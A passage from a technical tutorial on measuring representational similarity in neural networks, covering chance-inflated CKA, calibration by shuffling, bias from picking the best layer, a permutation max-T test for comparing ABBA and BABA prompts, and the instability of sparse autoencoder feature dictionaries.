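| Linear CKA | 0.64 | 0.93 | Paraphrase |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | 4 | 2 | Paraphrase |
| mKNN, $k=1$ | 1 | 0.5 | BABA |
| mKNN, $k=2$ | 0.5 | 1 | Paraphrase |

Swapping the names changes the activations more than rewording does when measured by CKA, but less when measured by mKNN with $k=1$. Raising $k$ to 2 reverses the result again. Cosine similarity shows no difference, because for single numbers it depends only on whether their signs match.

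### Is there a correct measure?

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) point out that similarity has no general ground truth, since networks can differ in many ways. Their benchmark of 24 similarity measures, *ReSi*, uses two substitutes. The first assumes that networks with different predictions should have different activations, which doesn't help when the researcher has deliberately matched the outputs. For the second, they build networks that should differ, for instance by training some of them on data with a shortcut that gives away the answer, and check whether a measure tells the groups apart. The equivalent of the second for prompts is a positive control, a pair of prompts that the researcher already knows the model processes by different routes.

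Three common measures failed a test of the second kind. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 random starts per group. In one group, an extra training term made neurons specialise in particular digits. Both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy. The average CKA between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks. RSA and Procrustes didn't separate the groups either. But the specialised networks relied on more distinct sets of neurons for different digits, and they scored 28% on heavily blurred images, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks.

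The likely reason is that a neuron is one coordinate axis, and a measure unaffected by rotation hardly depends on which axes carry a pattern. A high CKA between ABBA and BABA prompts is therefore poor evidence that the model used the same neurons or heads for both. The experiment compared small image networks with each other, so it doesn't measure how often this happens between two prompts in one language model.

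Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Contravariance Theory*, that the choice of measure matters little if the task is hard enough. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, the individual units the task requires must also match. But the guaranteed share of matching units is only the number the task requires divided by the width of the layer. If a task requires 50 units in a layer of 1,000, the theorem guarantees that at least 5% of the layer's units match. Choosing between two names probably doesn't require many units, and the theorem compares two networks rather than two prompts in one network, so it gives little reassurance that the choice of measure doesn't matter for the Mary prompts.

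### Wide activations look similar by chance

CKA can also be high for activations that are completely unrelated. Gröger and colleagues take two independent sets of activations, of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, in which the dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. They prove that

$$\mathbb E\left\lVert \frac{X_c^\top Y_c}{n-1}\right\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}.$$

The true covariance between any dimension of $X$ and any dimension of $Y$ is zero, but an estimate from $n$ prompts has a mean squared error of $1/(n-1)$. CKA sums all $d_xd_y$ of these squared errors. After the division in the CKA formula, the chance score grows in proportion to $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. For normally distributed activations of equal width, dividing the expected numerator by the expected denominator gives about $d/(n+d)$.

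Suppose the residual stream in the running example has 1,024 dimensions. With 100 prompts, unrelated activations would have a CKA of about 0.91, and with 10,000 prompts it would be about 0.09. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures.

The chance score for mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. If the two sets are unrelated, a prompt's $k$ neighbours in one set are a random draw from the remaining $n-1$ prompts, so on average that fraction of them will also be its neighbours in the second set. With $k=10$, the chance score is about 0.10 for 100 prompts and 0.001 for 10,000. In the four-prompt example it is 1/3 for $k=1$ and 2/3 for $k=2$, so the BABA score of 0.5 at $k=2$ was below chance. The chance score for Procrustes rises with width, as it does for CKA, while the chance score for RSA stayed near zero at every width in the simulations.

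Subtracting a paraphrase baseline removes much of the inflation, because the baseline has the same width and number of prompts as the main comparison. It doesn't restore the differences that inflation has shrunk. Gröger and colleagues show that even when two sets share a real but partial signal, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows. Suppose the true CKA is 0.81 between ABBA prompts and their paraphrases and 0.25 between ABBA and BABA. With 1,024 dimensions and 100 prompts, under the same simple assumptions, the researcher would measure about 0.98 and 0.93, so a gap of 0.56 would shrink to 0.05 and be easy to dismiss.

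The effect also distorts comparisons between recording sites. A single attention head's output has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so its CKA tends to be lower by chance alone.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that the ABBA prompts no longer line up with their own partners, and recomputing the score at least 200 times. If $\tau$ is the value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

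$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a measure whose maximum is 1. A raw CKA of 0.95 with $\tau=0.92$ becomes 0.375. If the prompts come from several templates, the researcher should shuffle only within each template, because the method assumes that the rows are interchangeable.

Calibration doesn't replace the paraphrase baseline. It tests whether an ABBA prompt is more similar to its own partner than to other BABA prompts, which is almost certain when partners share their names and their answer. A calibrated score can therefore be above zero even if the model uses different routes for the two prompts.

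### Do models converge on shared representations?

Calibration changed the evidence for the well-known Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability. Their calibration also corrected for reporting only the best-matching layers.

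| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairings) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, while larger models still agree more about which inputs are near neighbours. The qualifier "largely" is fair, since 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero. Calibration weakened the trend with capability, but all 204 pairings remained more alike than shuffled data under both kinds of measure.

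After calibration, the score from a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close points fell to about zero, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

### Vowels as an independent check

In most comparisons nobody knows the right answer, so when measures disagree, we can't tell which one is misleading. Khaous and Wisniewski found a case in speech where the answer can be worked out independently. Vowels differ in the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which standard signal processing can estimate from a recording. These estimates give the distance between any two vowels without using any of the models under study.

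They used recordings in 15 languages with between 5 and 28 vowel categories each, and compared 27 representations of the sound:

- eight trained speech and audio models;
- four neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound;
- three sets of spectral features that require no training;
- raw formant measurements;
- nine networks with random weights, as controls;
- a vision model given pictures of the sound at two frame rates, also as a control.

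For each representation, they averaged all recordings of a vowel into one row, then used RSA to compare the distances between vowels with the distances on the acoustic map. The median score was 0.90 for the trained models, 0.85 for the spectral features and 0.50 for the random networks. They wanted to measure the trained models' lead over the spectral features.

They first changed the measure. The table shows how well the rankings from different measures correlated.

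| Measures | All 27 representations | 16 without the controls | Same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The trained models ranked ahead of the spectral features on all three measures, by 6.7% to 9.4% of the range between a random network and a perfect match. But much of the agreement came from the easy contrast between trained networks and controls, and it fell when the controls were removed.

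This qualifies two older results that researchers often cite to show that the choice of measure matters. As Khaous and Wisniewski summarise them, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) altered representations in ways that change what a network computes and found that only some measures detected the change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) showed that one can push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes. Both findings concern deliberate alterations. Across 27 representations without such alterations, the measures gave almost the same coarse ranking and disagreed mainly about close competitors. One model's representations of the two name orders are probably much closer to each other than a trained network's are to a random one's, so the older warnings still apply to them.

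### Changing the vowels instead of the measure

Khaous and Wisniewski then kept RSA and changed which vowels they compared. They drew 500 random sets of five from the 28 English categories and, for each set, calculated the gap in RSA score between one trained speech model and one set of spectral features. The gaps from two sets differed by 0.146 on average, while the average gap was only 0.0545. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the spectral features would score higher in about a third of the sets.

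The average gap barely changed with the number of vowels, from 0.055 with five categories to 0.059 with all 28. The standard deviation of the gap across draws fell much more, from 0.144 with five categories to 0.047 with 12 and 0.023 with 20. Some of this fall is automatic, since any two sets of 20 from a pool of 28 share at least 12 members, but an arbitrary selection clearly affects the gap most when the set is small.

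Restricting the draws to sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages cut the standard deviation for five categories by only 22%. Four statistics of how well a set covered the vowel space explained only about a tenth of the variance in the gap, so Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category instead of summarising the set.

The scores also depended on how the recordings were grouped. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03.

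The rule for which recordings to include also affected the result. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, raising the duration cutoff from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank the spectral features' lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had expected to predict such effects by checking which vowels the cutoff removed. Across the 15 languages, the results of that check had a correlation of only 0.12 with the actual effect.

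The paper's subtitle claims that what you compare matters more than how you compare it. The evidence supports this for the size of the gap, but for rankings it depends on the number of categories. With 14 English categories, the choice of measure affected the ranking of the 16 representations without controls more than the choice of categories did. Rankings from two random selections of categories had a correlation of 0.84, while rankings from RSA and Procrustes had a correlation of 0.64. With five categories, the correlation between selections dropped to 0.31, and the choice of categories affected the ranking more than the measure did.

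### Choosing and grouping the prompts

The vowel figures don't apply directly to prompts. The 0.146 comes from five-category draws in a single language, and it describes two representations scored against an acoustic map, which prompts don't have. Each row was also an average of many recordings, and when Khaous and Wisniewski ran a further test without averaging, the differences between draws became negligible. They advise researchers whose rows are single inputs to apply the findings about inclusion rules but not those about grouping.

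For the Mary prompts, the warning therefore depends on how the researcher builds the rows. If each of the 100 prompts has its own row, the vowel study gives no reason to expect that exchanging some prompts for similar ones would change much. If the researcher instead averages the prompts within each of five sentence templates, RSA uses ten distances, and that is the situation in which the vowel rankings became unreliable. Keeping one row per prompt is safer. A researcher who needs averages should name every template and check whether the result holds when leaving out each one in turn.

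The findings about inclusion apply either way, because requiring matched outputs also determines which pairs are included. Tightening the researcher's divergence limit from 0.02 to 0.01 would drop more pairs, possibly the ones that the model handles differently. Describing the dropped pairs is unlikely to show whether the limit affects the readings, since the equivalent check worked poorly for vowels. Recomputing the readings at limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 would show this directly and takes little effort.

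The range of answers in the prompt set can also decide the result. Suppose the activations at the last position vary across prompts in two ways. One direction carries the answer ("Mary", "Kelly" and so on), has variance 9, and is identical for both name orders. Another direction carries something about the route, has variance 1, and is unrelated between the two orders. With plenty of prompts, CKA will be

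$$\frac{9^2}{9^2+1^2}=\frac{81}{82}\approx0.99,$$

even though the part about the route has nothing in common. Paraphrases can't score above 1, so the excess could never be larger than about 0.01. If every prompt had the answer "Mary", the first direction would no longer vary and CKA would fall to zero.

A prompt set with many answers can make two routes look the same under CKA only because their answers match. A set with one answer avoids this but supports a claim about that answer only. The researcher can instead build a separate set for each of several answers, run the same comparison on each, and report all the results.

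## Choosing the layer

After choosing a measure and 100 prompt pairs, the researcher in the Mary study must still choose among 24 layers. Many researchers compute a reading at every layer and report the best one. Gröger and colleagues call this widespread in work on representational similarity, where nobody knows beforehand which layers will match. As with the 96 readings earlier, readers can't judge the best of the 24 as they would a single reading.

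### The best layer is a maximum over many draws

Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on how far the search can raise the result. Suppose a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, that makes $M=L_AL_B$ similarity scores, and the researcher keeps the largest, $T_{\max}$. Assume that the two models' activations are unrelated, and that each score exceeds a common mean $\mu$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The probability that at least one of the $M$ scores does so is at most $M$ times larger:

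$$P(T_{\max}-\mu\ge t)\le M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side stays above 1 until $t$ reaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so it doesn't rule out a maximum that far above $\mu$. It follows that, for some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb E[T_{\max}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}.$$

This limit, like the earlier one for the 96 readings, holds however strongly the readings are correlated. The Mary study compares each layer with itself, so $M$ is 24. Searching all 576 pairs of layers would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 41%.

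Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how much searching for the best layer raises chance scores in four Polish language models with 32 to 60 layers. He tested whether activations distinguish questions about 42 famous people or places from questions about 42 invented ones. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen famous name ranks above a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance. When he shuffled the labels and picked the best layer afresh each time, the top 5% of scores began at about 0.70 to 0.74. For a single layer fixed in advance, the standard formula gives a threshold of about 0.60. His real scores were all 0.94 or higher, well above both thresholds, but a score of 0.68 from the best layer would wrongly look significant if judged by the single-layer threshold.

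Searching for the best layer can also decide the result of a comparison in advance. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, fitted probes at every stage of six models of brain recordings and compared the best stage with the output stage. If researchers pick the best stage by its test score, it can never score below the output stage, because the output stage is one of the candidates. When Jeon and colleagues picked it on separate validation data instead, the output stage scored higher in 9 of 36 cases. The peak score fell by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

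### Best layer against matched depth

Searching for the best layer also makes a comparison unfair if one side has more layers. In the vowel study, Khaous and Wisniewski compared trained speech models, which had 13 or 25 layers, with spectral features that had only one. Reporting each at its best layer compares the highest of up to 25 scores with a single score.

They therefore repeated the comparison at matched relative depth, using the layer at the same fraction of the way through each model. They report that none of the 32 paired comparisons held. They estimate the inflation from selecting layers at 5.2% of the range between a random network and a perfect match, which is about 0.026, or 46% of the median lead of 0.0564.

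It isn't clear what "survived" means here because, according to the paper's appendix, no baseline rivals a trained speech model under either protocol. The trained models evidently kept some lead, so the 46% is more informative.

The second test used dSprites, a set of images generated from known factors, so their correct arrangement is known exactly. Khaous and Wisniewski compared three trained vision models with four baselines that involve no learning. They also included a leave-one-out protocol, which presumably chooses the layer without using the case it is scored on.

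| | Best layer | Leave-one-out | Matched depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, mean score | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.448 |
| CLIP, mean score | 0.649 | 0.561 | 0.466 |
| ResNet-50, mean score | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Raw pixels, mean score | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Pairs that a baseline contests, of 12 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

At matched depth, raw pixels beat all three trained models. But luck may not explain all of the models' fall. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the fall under the leave-one-out protocol was only about half as large, which suggests that matched depth also moved these models to a layer worse for this task. Khaous and Wisniewski call matched depth one control among several and don't claim that it removes the advantage exactly.

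In the Mary study, both prompts pass through the same model, so comparing them at the same layer matches depth. The imbalance returns if the researcher compares the best of 24 CKA readings with the single reading from dictionary A at layer 12, or this model's best layer with that of a 48-layer model.

### Calibrating the maximum itself

To correct for the search, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle at every layer, then recompute all $M$ scores and keep the largest. They repeat this $K$ times to see how large the maximum gets by chance. As in the test with randomised networks, the p-value is $(1+b)/(K+1)$, where $b$ is the number of shuffles whose maximum is at least the observed maximum.

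For a maximum, this is the "maxT" procedure that Westfall and Young published in 1993. Calibrating each score separately and then taking the largest isn't enough, because in simulations with unrelated activations the result still grew with the number of layers.

The null hypothesis here is that the two sets of activations have no relationship, so rejecting it is evidence that they are similar. This is useful for claiming that two models are alike, but not for comparing the Mary prompts, whose shared names and answers almost guarantee a relationship. To find evidence of a difference, the researcher needs to test the null hypothesis that swapping the names changes the activations no more than rewording does.

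### A maximum test for two prompt conditions

For the second null, the researcher uses the same two-word rewording for both prompts in a pair. Each pair then has four prompts: ABBA and BABA in the original wording ($x_i$ and $y_i$) and both again in the new wording ($x_i'$ and $y_i'$). At layer $\ell$, the excess for pair $i$ is

$$E_{i\ell}=\tfrac12\big[d_\ell(x_i,y_i)+d_\ell(x_i',y_i')\big]-\tfrac12\big[d_\ell(x_i,x_i')+d_\ell(y_i,y_i')\big].$$

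The first bracket changes the name order and keeps the wording, and the second does the reverse. The test has six steps:

1. Compute $E_{i\ell}$ for all 100 pairs at all 24 layers.
2. At each layer, divide the mean excess by its standard error to get $t_\ell$.
3. Keep the largest of the 24 values as $T_{\text{obs}}$.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the labels of $y_i$ and $x_i'$, so that the change of wording counts as the change of name order and vice versa.
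5. Recompute all 24 values of $t_\ell$ and keep the largest.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times and compute the p-value as above.

Exchanging the two labels flips the sign of $E_{i\ell}$. *A Reproducible MEG/EEG Group Study With the MNE Software* describes how neuroscientists use the same method to compare two conditions within each person. One coin toss has to apply to all 24 layers of a pair to preserve the correlation between layers. The researcher must also not group $x_i$ with $y_i'$, since they differ in both name order and wording.

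Suppose the largest excess in cosine distance is 0.024, at layer 17, with a standard error of 0.010. That gives $T_{\text{obs}}=2.4$. If layer 17 had been the only layer tested, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.008. The researcher runs 1,999 relabellings, and in 140 of them the largest of the 24 values is at least 2.4. The corrected p-value is $141/2000$, or about 0.07.

Nine independent layers would give roughly this result. Their 5% threshold is about 2.53 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction would require about 2.87, because it divides 5% by 24 and does not account for the correlation.

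A researcher who also searched over the four similarity measures has to take the maximum over all 96 readings in steps 3 and 5. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance cannot be computed as an excess for a single pair, so the researcher swaps the activations of $y_i$ and $x_i'$ and recomputes the whole score. The spread of each score across relabellings can serve as its standard error.

### When the labels are not exchangeable

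The test is exact only if exchanging the labels leaves the probability of the data unchanged under the null. The two kinds of edit therefore have to be comparable in everything except what the researcher is studying. Length is easy to overlook. In Brzezinka's data, the number of tokens in an athlete's name distinguished famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the tokenizer. If the rewording adds a token and the name swap doesn't, the Mary test will compare a change of length with a change of order.

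Selecting pairs can also break the symmetry. If the researcher drops pairs whose ABBA and BABA outputs don't match but keeps pairs whose paraphrases don't match, the remaining name swaps will be unusually mild, so both checks need the same tolerance.

Pairs built from the same template may share an excess due to the template, so they don't count as independent evidence. The researcher therefore has to toss one coin per template to decide whether to flip the signs of all its pairs together. With 100 pairs from five templates, there are only $2^5=32$ ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. With four templates it is 1/16, so the test could never reach significance at the 5% level. Twenty templates with five pairs each would give more than a million assignments.

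### Why the excess is divided by its standard error

A maximum is sensitive to the noisiest layer. Suppose the standard error is 0.005 at layer 6 and 0.030 at layer 24. If the researcher compared raw excesses, layer 24 alone would raise the threshold to about 0.05. A real excess of 0.03 at layer 6 would then be missed, even though it is six standard errors above zero. Step 2 prevents this by dividing each excess by its standard error.

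*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to Gröger and colleagues' calibrated maximum. The average CKA between shuffled activations depends on their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. If both sets have effective dimension $r$, the average is $r/(n-1)$ for $n$ prompts, so it changes from layer to layer as $r$ does.

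With 100 prompts, a layer with $r=10$ has a chance score of about 0.10, and a layer with $r=60$ has one of about 0.61. Suppose their measured scores are 0.60 and 0.65. The threshold for the maximum will be near 0.61, so the calibrated maximum is about $(0.65-0.61)/(1-0.61)\approx0.10$. Calibrated on its own, the first layer would score about $(0.60-0.10)/(1-0.10)\approx0.56$. Calibrating the maximum hides this strong match because the second layer's high chance score raises the threshold.

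Shi and colleagues found that calibration can reverse a trend in best-layer scores. For LLaMA-1 models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it changed the correlation between model size and best-layer CKA with vision models from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend disappeared for BLOOMZ models and mostly disappeared for OpenLLaMA, but remained for Pythia. When they instead fixed the layer at mid depth or at the end, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families.

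The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each cover only three model sizes, too few to be statistically significant. Even so, the loss of the CKA trend in the previous section is weaker evidence against convergence than it first appeared. The objection doesn't affect mKNN, whose chance score is the same at every layer. In the Mary test, flipping signs makes the average excess zero at every layer, so layers differ only in spread. Step 2 handles those differences.

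### What each remedy costs

The corrected maximum is one of four remedies. The researcher can also fix a layer in advance, choose it using separate prompts, or test the whole profile of layers together. All four keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but some are more likely than others to detect a real difference.

The table treats the 24 layers as nine independent ones and keeps the 100 pairs and the standard deviation of 0.10. In the first case, name order has a real excess of 0.03 at only one layer. In the second, it has a real excess of 0.01 at all nine.

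| Remedy | Detects 0.03 at one layer | Detects 0.01 at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer fixed in advance, correctly | 91% | 26% |
| Layer fixed in advance, wrongly | 5% | 26% |
| Layer chosen on 50 pairs, tested on the other 50 | 51% | 17% |
| Average over the whole profile | 26% | 91% |
| Corrected maximum | 70% | 44% |

**A layer fixed in advance** is the best choice if the researcher knows where to look. Otherwise, it is the worst choice for finding a difference confined to one layer. Earlier work sometimes shows where to look. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* traced a signal in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises it, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the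 other name. A researcher who fixed layer 5 at the last token would miss the signal, because the heads that write it are in later layers.

The choice of layer also depends on which activations researchers record. A signal written to the residual stream in layer 8 stays there in later layers unless another component cancels it. The outputs of individual heads show the signal only in the layers that write it.

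What is known about the layers of one model may not apply to another. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for bias at every layer of GPT-2 small and BERT. In its harder setting, the best layer depended on the model and the kind of bias, and was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations. The last layer was never the best. The paper recommends scanning the layers of each model. This is a sensible way to find a layer, but the best layer's score will be inflated if the researcher reports it from the same scan. The paper's estimate that the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points may be inflated for the same reason, since some gain is expected from picking the highest score.

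**Choosing the layer on separate prompts** removes the inflation without requiring exchangeable labels. Brzezinka's scores stayed between 0.93 and 0.99 when he chose the layer on held-out data. The disadvantage is greater with weaker effects, because half the pairs go into choosing the layer and the choice may be wrong. The researcher picks the right layer only about 73% of the time in the first column of the table. However, prompts from a template are easy to generate, and another 100 pairs would remove much of this disadvantage.

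Using **the whole profile** can mean plotting all 24 excesses, which shows every layer but leaves readers to decide what counts as a difference. A test on the average works well for a difference spread across many layers, but dilutes one confined to a few. Cluster tests are a compromise in which the researcher adds up the $t$ values of neighbouring layers that exceed some cutoff, keeps the largest sum, and compares it with the largest sums after relabelling.

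Cluster tests still favour broad effects. *Cluster-based computational methods for mass univariate analyses of event-related brain potentials/fields* illustrates this with an artificial brain recording that contains a brief effect of 25 microvolts at three electrodes and a longer one of 7 microvolts at eight. The weaker effect has the larger cluster sum. A significant cluster also gives only a rough location, so *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations*, an EEG study of face perception, uses cluster tests only as complementary evidence.

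**The corrected maximum** is never the most powerful choice in the table, but it does reasonably well in both columns. It seems the best default for the Mary study, since nobody has traced the circuit in this 24-layer model. It supports only the claim that, at one or more layers, swapping the names changes the activations more than rewording does. Testing whether later layers use that difference requires an intervention such as activation patching.

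### Token position

Choosing a token position after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing a layer that way. Searching over six positions and 24 layers gives 144 readings instead of 24. This raises the upper bound on the expected maximum of $M$ readings, $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ standard errors, from about 2.5 to about 3.2.

Researchers who record brain activity must likewise choose which times and scalp sites to test. *An ERP study on verb bias and thematic role assignment* tested every channel over the whole first second after each stimulus, to avoid the bias of picking a window. To extend the six-step test in the same way, the researcher takes the maximum over every layer and position, and uses a single coin toss per pair for all of them.

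In the Mary prompts, the choice of token matters because the signal moves from one token to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that it starts at the second "John", where some heads register the name's earlier position. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then copy it to the last token, "to". Replacing the earlier heads' output with output from sentences in which the name had appeared elsewhere reduced the model's preference for the right answer by at least 88% as much as replacing the later heads' output in the same way. Using sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. An early-layer reading taken only at "to" could therefore miss a difference that already exists four tokens earlier.

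The paraphrases limit which positions the researcher can test. The rewording suggested earlier changes "store" to "shop" and "gave" to "handed". Both words come after "went", so at "went" the original and its paraphrase are identical and the distance between their activations is zero. Swapping the names does change the activations there, so the excess is positive whatever the model does with name order. At the second "John", only one of the two new words has appeared, so the baseline is probably still too low.

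A better paraphrase for this purpose makes both changes before the second "John", for example "When Mary and John drove to the shop, John gave the bag to". If each word is one token, this leaves six usable positions, from the comma to the final "to". At each position, all four prompts have the same token, and both edits have already occurred.

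## Choosing the feature dictionary

The readings so far compare raw activations. With dictionaries A, B and C, the researcher in the Mary study instead rewrites each activation as a short list of active features and compares the lists. A list is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity because it seems to show where two prompts differ as well as how much. But the list depends on how someone built the dictionary, and the researcher must make several more choices to turn it into a finding.

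### From two activations to a list of differing features

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which gives each feature a coefficient, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions weighted by those coefficients. For an activation $h$,

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. The comparison has five steps:

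1. Train or download a dictionary for the layer. Whoever trained it chose its size, its architecture, the amount of training text, and the random seed that sets its starting weights.
2. Encode both activations. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest coefficients. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive one, and a penalty during training keeps their number low. Either way, the dictionary comes with a level of sparsity.
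3. Decide which features count as active, by requiring a coefficient above zero or above some higher threshold.
4. Compute the overlap.
5. List the features that differ, choose some to show, and label them.

The usual overlap measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features active in both prompts divided by the number active in at least one. If $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the two sets of active features,

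$$J=\frac{|S_x\cap S_y|}{|S_x\cup S_y|},\qquad J_w=\frac{\sum_j\min(z_j(x),z_j(y))}{\sum_j\max(z_j(x),z_j(y))}.$$

The second formula weights features by their coefficients. Suppose three features have coefficients 5, 1 and 0 in one prompt and 5, 0 and 1 in the other. The Jaccard index is 1/3 if any feature with a positive coefficient counts as active, and 1 if the threshold is 2. The second formula gives 5/7, or about 0.71.

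### A split feature

Dictionary size can change the result just as much. Suppose the ABBA activation is (4.8, 1.4, 2) and the BABA activation is (4.8, −1.4, 2).

A small dictionary has a "name" feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and a "giving" feature with direction (0, 0, 1). It gives both prompts the same coefficients, 4.8 for "name" and 2 for "giving". A larger dictionary keeps "giving" but splits "name" into two features with directions (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0.96, −0.28, 0). An encoder can learn to activate only the one that fits, so the ABBA prompt activates the first and the BABA prompt the second, each with coefficient 5.

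| | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the ABBA prompt | name, giving | name 1, giving |
| Active in the BABA prompt | name, giving | name 2, giving |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 0.33 |
| Weighted Jaccard index | 1 | 0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstructions | 1 | 0.86 |

The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.86 throughout. The small dictionary can't represent the second number, the only one that differs, so the whole difference is in the reconstruction error. The larger dictionary can represent it, but the Jaccard index counts "name 1" and "name 2" as entirely unrelated even though their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.84. Reporting the similarity of the reconstructions and the size of the errors alongside the overlap would reveal both problems.

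Researchers call this feature splitting. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations despite splitting. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. For instance, a feature for "lion" may be active while a feature for words starting with L stays off. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

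The paraphrase baseline corrects for some of this, because rewording a prompt can also move its activation from one half of a split feature to the other. It won't help if the split follows name order.

### How much two dictionaries have in common

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, making the paired directions as similar as possible each time. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

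By this rule, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained for Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, as did those that allowed more active features at a time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

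Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should measure it routinely. They use the mean correlation coefficient. For two dictionaries with $m$ features each, with directions $d_j$ and $d'_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1m\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\cos\left(d_j,d'_{\pi(j)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. Frequent features were more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.964 in the most frequent group and 0.514 in the rarest.

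The two sets of numbers conflict less than they seem to, because 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of features that recur. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass the 0.7 cutoff. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting an average similarity, the share of features above the cutoff, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and recorded the residual stream instead of a feedforward layer's output. They tried several settings for each architecture and kept the most consistent one, so 0.80 is closer to the best a researcher can achieve than to what an arbitrary downloaded dictionary will have.

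Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) supports Paulo and Belrose. The main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. The table compares architectures of the same size. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

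| Architecture | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Features that reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
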